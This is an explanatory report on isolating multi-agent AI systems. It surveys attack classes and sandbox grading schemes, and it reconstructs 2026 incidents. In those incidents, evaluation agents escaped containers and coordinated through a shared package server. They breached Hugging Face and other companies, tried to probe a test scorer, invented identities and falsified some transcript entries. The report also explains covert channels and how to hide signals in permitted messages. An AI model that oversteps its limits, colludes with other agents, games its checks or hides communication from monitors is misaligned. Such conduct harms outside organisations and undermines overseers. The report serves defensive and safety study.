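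The main control is to limit how each entry can be used according to its recorded origin, as SEAgent does. An address from a web page could appear in a list of suggestions, but the mailer couldn't send anything to it until the user confirmed the address. Agents should also be unable to edit their own standing instructions. Dated snapshots let an operator roll the store back to a point before the hostile note was saved, but this also removes any useful notes saved since then.

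### Misuse of a credential the agent legitimately holds

The mailer must be able to send mail, so an attacker may only need to change one detail of a legitimate request. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor. An injected instruction can redirect the report to the attacker or add the attacker as a second recipient. In the second case, the supervisor still receives the report, so checking that the task succeeded would not reveal the attack.

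This breaks confidentiality, and checking the name of the tool doesn't help because sending mail is what the agent is meant to do. The supervisor has to check the arguments as well. If R is the set of recipients the user approved and F the set of files they approved for this task, the rule is

allow send(r, f) only if r is in R and f is in F

The supervisor must fix R and F before the agents read any untrusted text, or a hostile page could add to them. It must also check anyone copied on the email and the body of the email, since the mailer could paste a private file into the text.

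Even a full check of recipients and files can miss false content. *The Devil is in the Context* also describes an injected instruction that makes the agent report a $500 invoice as $50. The recipient and the type of message are both correct, so the check doesn't catch the wrong amount. This is an integrity failure, and the remedy is to compare the amount with the original invoice.

A separate program that holds the credential will still send a harmful message if its rules allow the request. A drafts-only credential makes the user the last check, but a user who approves fifty drafts a day may stop reading them carefully.

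### Output that a trusted program later acts on

The coder's sandbox controls what the coder can do while it runs, but the coder's output may go to a program outside the sandbox with much wider access. An ordinary image of the chart is fairly safe, but a spreadsheet with macros, a build script or a configuration file can contain commands. If the user's computer runs them, the machine loses its integrity even though the coder never escaped the sandbox. Docker's shared project folder creates this risk when it contains files that run automatically.

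In Zhang and colleagues' AgentWorm experiments, the agent also wrote to a startup file during one session, and the main OpenClaw program treated it as trusted in the next. Telling agents not to change their own configuration reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Blocking all but a few harmless shell commands stopped the planted commands from running, but agents still saved the instruction in about 75% of trials and passed it on in about 70%.

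Running all tools in an ordinary Docker container reduced the attack's success to zero. The attack arrived through a permitted channel, but it needed its changes to the startup file to last, and these stayed in the container and disappeared when the session ended. The container would not have stopped the mailer from obeying a hostile message during the current session. Zhang and colleagues also found that none of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files they collected from GitHub had this sandbox turned on.

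The general defense is to treat everything that leaves a sandbox as untrusted input. The supervisor can limit output to simple formats such as images, keep it out of folders whose contents run automatically, and require a person to review code before it leaves. Programs that must process riskier files can run in a separate sandbox. The same care applies to shared services, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet.

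### Red Hat's test of a VM and an egress policy

Defending against some attacks takes a stronger boundary, others call for a rule about what may cross it, and many systems need both. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, a small comparison Red Hat published in July 2026, tested the same coding agent in three setups. The first was a microVM with no filter on outgoing traffic. The second was an ordinary container under NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts files and system calls and applies an egress policy, a list of permitted network destinations. The third combined the microVM with OpenShell.

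The first attack sent the agent's environment variables, which can include access keys, to another machine. The second used a known bug in the Linux kernel to change a file shared by containers on the same host.

| Protection | Sending out private data | Kernel exploit |
|---|---|---|
| VM alone | Succeeded | Stopped |
| Egress policy alone | Stopped | Succeeded |
| VM and egress policy | Stopped | Stopped |

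Red Hat sells the VM product and recommends the combination, so it has an interest in this result. It also chose the two attacks, one for each kind of protection. The pattern is still convincing because it follows from how the mechanisms work. A VM doesn't filter network traffic by destination, and a policy program that relies on the host's kernel can't be trusted once that kernel is compromised. Red Hat has published the files needed to repeat the test.

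The test didn't cover several harder cases. Red Hat ran the data-theft command directly instead of persuading the model to run it, which is a fair way to test a policy that should hold even when the model is fooled. But the policy allowed connections only to the model server. The mailer also needs to reach the mail provider, and a policy that checks only destinations would let a harmful email through. The kernel exploit failed outright inside the VM, so the test didn't show what an agent could do after taking over the guest's kernel. A kernel update would have stopped this exploit in all three setups.

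### How much a covert channel can carry

The attacks so far use channels that the designers meant to allow. If the operator closes or filters those, two cooperating agents may still be able to signal through something they share, such as processor load. The coder could keep the processor busy for one second to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0, while the mailer times its own work. These channels are often slow, so the damage depends on the size of the secret. At r bits per second, leaking n bits takes

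t = n / r

At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes a little over four minutes to leak. A 100-gigabyte file, roughly the size of a language model with 50 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, holds 800 billion bits and would take about 25,000 years. A slow channel can therefore do serious damage by leaking the key that protects a model's weights, even though it is too slow to leak the weights themselves.

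Errors make a channel slower. If a random fraction p of the bits arrive wrong, the highest reliable rate is

C = r × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If one bit in ten is wrong, a channel that sends one bit per second carries about 0.53 useful bits per second, and sending the key takes about eight minutes. Adding noise to the timing therefore gives limited protection unless there is a lot of it.

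The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, set thresholds for covert channels. It called rates above 100 bits per second high, partly because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.

| Rate | Orange Book guidance | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | Systems should be able to audit channels faster than this | 43 minutes | About 250,000 years |
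| 1 bit per second | Slower channels are acceptable in most settings | 4 minutes | About 25,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | Faster channels count as high | 3 seconds | About 250 years |

These thresholds are a poor guide to protecting keys, since a channel just below the "acceptable" rate can leak a whole key in a few minutes. Comparing the leak time with how long the secret stays valid is more useful. If a 256-bit credential expires after two minutes, a channel of one bit per second can reveal at most 120 bits, leaving too many to guess. The same expiry time gives no protection against a channel of 100 bits per second.

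Two agents can also hide a signal in a message they are allowed to send. If the coder can choose between two equally natural wordings at 256 places in a long report, that one report can carry the whole key. Running the agents on separate hardware doesn't affect this channel. A fixed format with few choices reduces what each message can carry, and a limit on the number of messages caps the total rate.

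### Attack classes and isolation levels

The matrix below assumes that each agent has its own boundary at the level named, with no protection from other levels, and that agents still exchange messages and files through the supervisor. "Conditional" means the level resists the attack under the conditions in the last column.

In the lower rows, logical separation does better than the stronger levels because only the supervisor has information about what a message is for. The supervisor's checks work best behind one of the stronger boundaries, where no agent can tamper with them.

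| Attack class | Logical | Process | Container | Virtual machine | Separate hardware | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing another agent's private memory | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Resisted | Resisted | Logical: no agent runs code in the supervisor. Process: separate accounts. Container: no excess privileges |
| Exploiting a bug in a shared kernel or hypervisor | Not addressed | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Resisted | Prompt updates and few exposed functions; no unknown bug within reach |
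| Exhausting shared memory or processor time | Not addressed | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Resisted | Enforced limits; the host itself doesn't crash |
| Leaking data through a shared processor or its caches | Not addressed | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Resisted | Dedicated cores, separate caches and processor protections turned on |
| Hostile instructions in permitted messages | Conditional | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Fixed message formats and rules based on origin |
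| Poisoned shared memory | Conditional | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Correct origin labels that limit how agents use each entry |
| Misuse of a legitimate credential | Conditional | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Checks on recipients, files and content |
| Approved output that a trusted program later runs | Conditional | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Simple formats only, or review before release |
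| Signals hidden in permitted messages | Conditional | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Formats and message limits that keep the rate below a stated maximum |

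## How did agents described as isolated reach real systems in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents in their test environments had broken into other organisations' computers. The tests measured how well a model can attack computer systems, so the developers had told the agents to carry out attacks, but only inside a simulation. The same four questions apply to each case: what isolation the developer stated, what isolation was in place, which boundary or permitted channel failed, and who noticed and when.

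In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents got past existing controls. In most of the other cases, the developer and its testing partner mistakenly believed a network restriction was in place.

### The environment OpenAI described

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company called the test environment "highly isolated" and wrote that the only network access was for installing software packages through an internal server. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with more detail on this setup.

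The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that ask an agent to build a working attack on a known software weakness. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents couldn't contact public package sites, so they had to get packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI hosted for this purpose. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and kept copies.

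The first description was accurate about direct network access but omitted that many runs shared a package server. Until early July, many also shared a credential for it. The server had the internet access that the containers lacked, so a flaw in it could let every agent reach the internet at once.

### Why a sandbox for each agent did not separate the agents

Two agents in separate containers can still affect each other if both can read and change the same data, as they could on the package server.

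The fullest account of how the agents used Artifactory is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators understood that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see traces of other agents' package requests before any of them tried to communicate. They needed no more permission to leave a message than to install a package, and when one agent left a request for help, others found it and replied.

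Rushby's test for interference gives the same result. Deleting one agent's actions on the server from the record changes which entries another agent sees there. The agents therefore interfered with one another, and would have done so even if every container had worked perfectly.

A shared server of this kind connects every pair of agents that can use it. For n agents, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) / 2

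METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, which connected about 719,000 pairs of agents. Stronger containers would not have removed any of those connections.

The server also connected agents that ran at different times. Lampson required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Deleting a container after each run comes close to meeting this requirement, but the server kept what the agents had written. On July 19, agents based on another internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

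The reader, the coder and the mailer would have the same problem if each ran in its own virtual machine but all installed packages through one such server, because the coder could leave a message there that the mailer later reads. To separate them, the operator would have to give each agent its own package store, or offer a fixed set of approved packages through a service that reveals nothing about other agents' requests.

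### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's reconstruction begins almost three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote a first file to the package server | |
| May 12 | Left a first note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
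| June 26 | Gained administrator rights on the server | |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4 | Overloaded the server, which went down | |
| July 5–6 | | Responders found the compromise, took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and rebuilt the server |
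| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know how significant the communication between agents was. This explanation is plausible for the May sighting, which came from a different team. It is harder to accept for June 27, when responders had already linked the alert to an improvised message board and an internal route through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, stating that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

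The July repair closed the known route to administrator rights and, as a side effect of the rebuild, erased the messages. The agents still shared a server that could reach the internet, and within two days they were again using it to exchange messages and access the internet.

Erasing the messages couldn't undo the effects of training either. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the earlier message board existed, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. OpenAI thinks this probably made agents more likely to try the package server again. If so, the model carried a habit from one set of runs to the next, and a sandbox around a single run can't prevent that.

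### From the package server to Hugging Face

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. METR found that three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the board.

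The container boundary failed as well. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine beneath their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but they allowed access to the package server, and the agent reached the internet through that instead.

The agents also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer says the customer had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code inside its sandboxes. He says Modal's own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI's findings support this. Modal's sandbox protected the rest of its platform, but the agents could still attack others from inside the sandbox.

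On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials already exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production data-processing workers, copy four private code repositories and gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Of the 533 agents that METR identified as already active on the board, over 90% quickly joined in. In total, about 700 agents took part.

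Hugging Face noticed the breach first, cut off the agents on July 13, and disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data.

On July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. The same day, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already cancelled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI discovered its own responsibility. The discovery came on July 20, 55 days after agents had first reached the internet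 through the package server.

OpenAI then required every workload in this research environment to run in a microVM, and at first blocked all outgoing network access from these workloads. It eventually removed the package server too, which closed the channel between agents that the microVMs alone would have left open.

### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into three organisations' systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the test environments.

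According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The network restriction described in the prompt did not exist, so the models didn't need to defeat a sandbox.

The false statement may have made the problem worse. The models were looking for a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network, and they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional company's name matched a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data.

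In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials. In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. The registry's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but this did not lead anyone to discover the misconfigured test.

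Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The missing network restriction supports that view, as does the fact that the research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Opus 4.7's behaviour supports it less well, because in all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. A better description in the prompt might have prevented some of this, but the developer should not have to depend on the model's judgement to keep a test offline.

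On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case involving its models, which Irregular had reported to it on July 29. A test that was supposed to be offline had internet access. As in Anthropic's first incident, the models had been told there was no internet access, and the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website and used credentials it found there. The similarities suggest that both companies may have used the same test, though neither has confirmed this.

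Meta's case followed within days. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach and its cause in its statement, but not those changes.

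Google's case happened in May but became public later. Willison relays a report that Gemini hacked three companies during a test that Irregular ran, and Google confirmed the hacks. The report groups the case with the incidents at the other three developers, so a misconfigured connection is the likely cause. Google's confirmation doesn't by itself establish which restriction was missing or who first noticed.

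In a post quoted by CyberScoop, Irregular acknowledged that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions with its test environments. The four developers' cases shouldn't count as four independent findings about AI sandboxes, because they share an evaluator and OpenAI reports that Irregular told it of related incidents at other labs from the same testing environment. A simple check for internet access from inside each environment before a test might have prevented most of these cases.

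### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a superficially similar incident in July, but it had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the simulated networks agents were allowed to attack and some off-limits systems, but didn't explain how agents could use the open internet.

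AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services in ways the task didn't require. In the most serious case, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence open-source software maintainers. AISI found no resulting harm and reported that no model had escaped its sandbox.

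Here the isolation worked as built, but the agents' effects went beyond the limits AISI had intended, through ordinary, permitted internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also treats this incident separately from those caused by a misconfiguration.

AISI noticed sooner than the others. The test began on July 25, and AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

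### Network filters that miss some traffic

A network restriction can also fail because it overlooks one kind of traffic. One common restriction filters DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to limit which sites a program can reach.

Suppose a filter allows the coder's container to look up only approved names. If the container can also send traffic that the filter doesn't check, the coder still has a way out that the restriction was meant to block.

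This weakness differs from that of the shared package server. An egress policy can have a sensible list of approved destinations and still fail if some traffic bypasses the component that checks the list. It is safer to block all outgoing traffic by default, at a point the agent can't control, and open only the routes the task needs. OpenAI now plans two independent layers of network controls for its high-risk research runs, one at the sandbox and one across the wider group of machines, so that a gap in one layer doesn't necessarily let traffic out.

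### First accounts and later findings

Several of the first public accounts changed as the investigations continued. The table also gives the basis for each later finding, because some rest on system records and others on interpretations of what the agents wrote.

| Subject | First public account | Later finding | Basis for the later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of OpenAI's agents | A "highly isolated" environment | Agents in separate runs had exchanged notes through a shared server since May | OpenAI's system records |
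| Main model in the attack | An unnamed "pre-release" model | A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release | OpenAI's statement |
| Purpose of the attack | To obtain test solutions | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked | METR's reading of agents' messages and reasoning |
| Anthropic's incidents | Three | Four | Anthropic's later reviews |

Many agents could already produce the answers that ExploitGym required, but they had concluded from the test's published description that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

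OpenAI's August technical report still describes agents looking for solutions online, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* discusses both solutions and the scorer. The two explanations are compatible, since different agents could have been looking for different things in the same systems. METR has better evidence about which mattered more, because it examined the messages as well as about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

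METR's evidence also has limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with METR, supplied the data and could remove confidential information. METR states that the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule out deception in the model's analysis.

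METR found that the agents had falsified small entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently as tests. The number of messages and the breach of Hugging Face are well established because there is evidence of both in several places. The agents' motives and the exact division of work between them are less certain.

METR didn't check OpenAI's account of the months before the attack, its response or its repairs, so the timeline of missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence against itself, but an outside investigator might have found more.

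Anthropic's count of incidents changed after further searching. It later described a two-stage scan in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial search had flagged for signs of internet access. The scan covered 481 million transcripts in total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found the four known incidents again, all from the same evaluation partner, and nothing else as severe. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic didn't overlook a large number of similar cases, but the scan could find only incidents that left signs in the transcripts.

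### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off some protections to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's agents ran without its products' usual instructions, review of risky actions, and classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse.

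After the attack, OpenAI measured how often agents compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the agents with the instructions and surrounding software of an OpenAI product could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on one test, so the reduction may not hold elsewhere. The result is still a good reason not to assume that customers' agents behave like the ones in July.

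Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The total includes every run where Claude could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test, so this ratio does not measure how often a particular setup fails. The rate could be much higher among runs with the faulty connection and a hard-to-reach target, and much lower for an ordinary product with different tools and safeguards.

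OpenAI's numbers are even harder to turn into a rate because the agents influenced one another. Each run was closer to a separate trial before the message board existed. After that, one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others attempted, so the 700 agents that joined the attack can't be counted as 700 independent failures.

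## How can an isolation level be named and graded?

SP 800-53 Revision 5, NIST's catalogue of security controls, is the closest thing to an official vocabulary. US federal agencies choose controls from it, usually starting from a baseline, which is a standard set of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems. Three of the catalogue's controls deal with separation.

| Control | What it requires | Baselines that include it |
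|---|---|---|
| SC-39, process isolation | A separate execution domain for each running process | Low, moderate and high |
| SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | Hardware mechanisms that separate security domains and enforce policy between them | None |
| SC-50, software-enforced separation | Software mechanisms that do the same | None |

According to STIGViewer's *Process Isolation*, a copy of SC-39, a system can meet the requirement by giving each process its own address space. Open Security Architecture's copy counts both sandboxing and virtualization as process isolation. An ordinary process, a container and a virtual machine can therefore all satisfy SC-39, so a claim of compliance doesn't show which one the operator used.

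The other two controls come closer to grading. According to CSF Tools' *SC-49*, hardware enforcement is stronger than software enforcement, but the wording leaves unclear which category a VM belongs in. The processor and hypervisor enforce a VM's boundary together, as the processor and kernel do for an ordinary process, so someone reading the control loosely could call almost any separation hardware-enforced.

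SC-49 and SC-50 let the organisation choose its security domains, which CSF Tools' *SC-50* calls "organization-defined security domains". An operator could name the reader, the coder and the mailer as three domains, and the controls would then apply between agents, but the baselines don't require operators to do so.

### NIST's newer work on agents

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists multi-agent systems among five proposed uses. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) When NIST updated the project page on October 20, 2026, the only overlay text on it was an annotated outline for predictive AI, and the project had not yet published any levels for multi-agent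 systems.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines agent systems to include those with several sub-agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices include defining security boundaries and permitted actions for each agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds single-use infrastructure and strict lists of network destinations. This advice is useful for deciding what to set up, but it does not rank containers against VMs.

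NIST also published ten tenets for agent identity in October. Each agent should have its own identity, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. One login for the whole assistant would not meet these tenets, however well the operator had isolated the three agents. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

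### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

Outside government, the most detailed attempt at grading is the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, an open project from March 2026. Its author, georgebuilds, complains in the blog post *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* that "sandboxed" means a Docker container to one team, a microVM to another and a read-only folder to a third. The project therefore scores seven layers separately: compute isolation (what separates the agent from the host), resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging.

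aliathiullah, in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, reposts the full scoring rules. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4.

| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An open network |
| 1 | A convention the agent can ignore | A proxy setting that a program can skip |
| 2 | Separate software that the operator can reconfigure | A plain container |
| 3 | The kernel, with rules nobody can loosen during the session | A system-call filter |
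| 4 | The processor, or the absence of the thing to protect | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

A second number, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can set the limit. An on/off switch scores 1, a list of permitted addresses 2, and a rule that inspects each request 3. The project presents the scores as a profile, which it calls a fingerprint, and does not give an overall grade.

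Suppose the coder runs in a plain container with one gigabyte of memory and access only to its working folder. The network is open, the key to the language model is in an environment variable, and the supervisor logs every command. The table compares this with a microVM used in the same way, and with the same container after the operator forces all its traffic through a proxy on the host. The proxy allows connections only to the model server and adds the key itself, so the key never enters the container.

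| Layer | Container, open network | MicroVM, open network | Container behind a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Resource limits | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Files | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Network | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Control over actions | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Logging | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Data theft* | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Addressed |
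| *Escape to the host* | Partly addressed | Addressed | Partly addressed |

The last two rows follow from fixed thresholds. Data theft counts as addressed when

min(files, network, credentials) ≥ 2

and as partly addressed when at least one of the three reaches 2. Moving the coder from a container to a microVM raises three scores and leaves this result unchanged, because the microVM can still send anything to anyone. The proxy does more against data theft than the microVM does, though it does nothing about a kernel bug.

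The rules leave room for judgment. A container with a system-call filter scores 3, but a later instruction reserves 3 for gVisor or something stronger. Since Docker normally applies such a filter, two careful people could score the same container differently. The folder restriction would score 3 by itself, but it gets 2 here because a protection that depends on the compute boundary can't be rated stronger than that boundary.

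The scale also makes too few distinctions at the top. A microVM and a confidential VM both score 4, although only the confidential VM protects the agent's memory from its host. The glossary describes a 4 as leaving nothing to bypass, which is too strong. In the Trail of Bits test, a model escaped from a VM that relied on the processor's virtualization. It also froze the host under Firecracker, where the taxonomy's thresholds would mark resource exhaustion as addressed.

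### When the weaker product still decides

No product covers all seven layers well, so the project advises combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. The author's post combines E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in microVMs, with Warden, a policy tool. E2B scores 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets in its environment variables. Warden scores 2, so the pair scores 2.

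That is correct only if an attack has to get past both products. For scores a and b at one layer, a better rule is

- max(a, b) if the attacker has to defeat both protections;
- min(a, b) if defeating either one is enough.

Red Hat's combination of a microVM and an egress policy fits the maximum because every outgoing connection had to pass the policy and every system call stayed inside the VM.

For credentials, the combined score should often be the lower of the two tools' scores. If Warden guards one copy of a key while another copy stays in E2B's environment variables, the agent will read the exposed copy, so the pair should score 1. The higher score holds only after someone has removed the secrets from the VM, and combining the two profiles doesn't show whether that has been done.

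A product's score can also depend on where it runs. The firewall inside a KVM-Agent guest scores only 1 under the taxonomy's definition, because an agent with administrator rights can switch it off. The rules partly address this problem by letting limits and logs score higher than the sandbox itself only if they are kept outside it. Anyone combining two products still has to find out which protections would fail if the agent took over the guest.

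The minimum matters more with several agents. If the coder works in a microVM and the reader in an ordinary process, and both hold the mail credential, an attacker will go after the reader to get it, and the coder's rating of 4 doesn't protect it.

The maximum understates isolation when one layer is nested inside another. A container inside a VM scores 4 for compute isolation, the same as the VM alone, even though an agent that starts in the container has to break out of both.

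### An attempt to score OpenAI's test environment

Coder's chief executive tried the taxonomy on the environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. He concluded in TechRadar that public disclosures alone were mostly not enough to produce a profile.

OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism, so he could not score compute isolation. He found nothing about resource limits or files. Network isolation looked like a 2, because agents had one approved way out and broke through it using a previously unknown flaw. He scored credentials at 0 or 1. He gave control over actions the same range because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test. Logging existed, but nobody quickly connected OpenAI's records with the intrusion that Hugging Face had seen. He couldn't apply the threshold for data theft because inputs were missing.

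He also has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that the difference between sandboxes is measurable. Still, the empty layers are hard to dispute, because anyone can check what OpenAI's announcement left out.

The credential score is less well supported. He bases it on stolen credentials that let the agents move through Hugging Face's systems, but the agents found such credentials on the open internet, and the taxonomy's credential layer covers secrets the agent can reach inside its sandbox. A low score might still be right for the earlier runs, because they shared a credential for the package server.

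OpenAI's August technical report filled some of the gaps. But even a complete profile would have had no entry for the messages that agents left one another on the package server. The taxonomy's network layer would have listed the server as one approved destination.

The article lists two other omissions. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as automatic shutdown or replacing exposed credentials. The logging score measures how complete and tamper-resistant the records are, but not how soon a person hears about a problem.

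The project has scored 26 products, and its author marks version 1.0 as pending community review. Coder's chief executive notes that nearly all the entries come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. Under the rules reposted by aliathiullah, such scores are preliminary. The rules also describe a small program for checking the claims from inside a sandbox, though it can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox and may mistake some VMs for an unprotected computer. Until more people run it, a published profile mostly records what a vendor says about its product.

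### Tooling, host and network

The UK's AI Security Institute uses fewer categories. Its August 2025 publication, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools a model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the machine it runs on or damaging it, and network isolation controls its contact with outside systems. The toolkit offers Docker containers for a simple start and full virtual machines for high-risk tests, and the people responsible for each test choose the isolation it needs.

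Treating tooling as a separate axis suits the assistant well. The coder runs arbitrary programs, so it needs a strong host boundary, but it doesn't need a network. The mailer has to reach the mail provider but runs no code, so an ordinary process may be enough for it. A single ranking by type of sandbox would put the mailer at the bottom, even though its restricted tools provide most of its containment. The three axes would also have fairly described AISI's own test of July 2026, in which the sandboxes held and the network was open by design.

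AISI's axes describe one agent's relation to its tools, its host and the outside world. Two agents could each rate well on all three axes and still write to the same store.

### Schemes that include other agents

*Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, addresses this gap. FINOS asks for separate containers, or separate VMs for critical agents, and for separate databases, caches, encryption keys and service accounts, with no shared credentials. It also asks for a matrix of which agents can communicate and for filters that pass only authorised types of data. For the assistant, the matrix might allow messages from the reader to the coder and from the coder to the mailer, but none in the other direction.

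The guidance has no scores, so a bank could follow it with either containers or VMs and describe both in the same words. It is also inconsistent about what to separate. One principle gives each agent its own environment, but most of the detailed instructions apply to each *type* of agent. Separating by type is fine when agents have different jobs, such as reading, coding and sending mail. But the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's main message board were all working on the same test, and an operator could reasonably have counted them as one type. They would then all have shared the same databases and service accounts.

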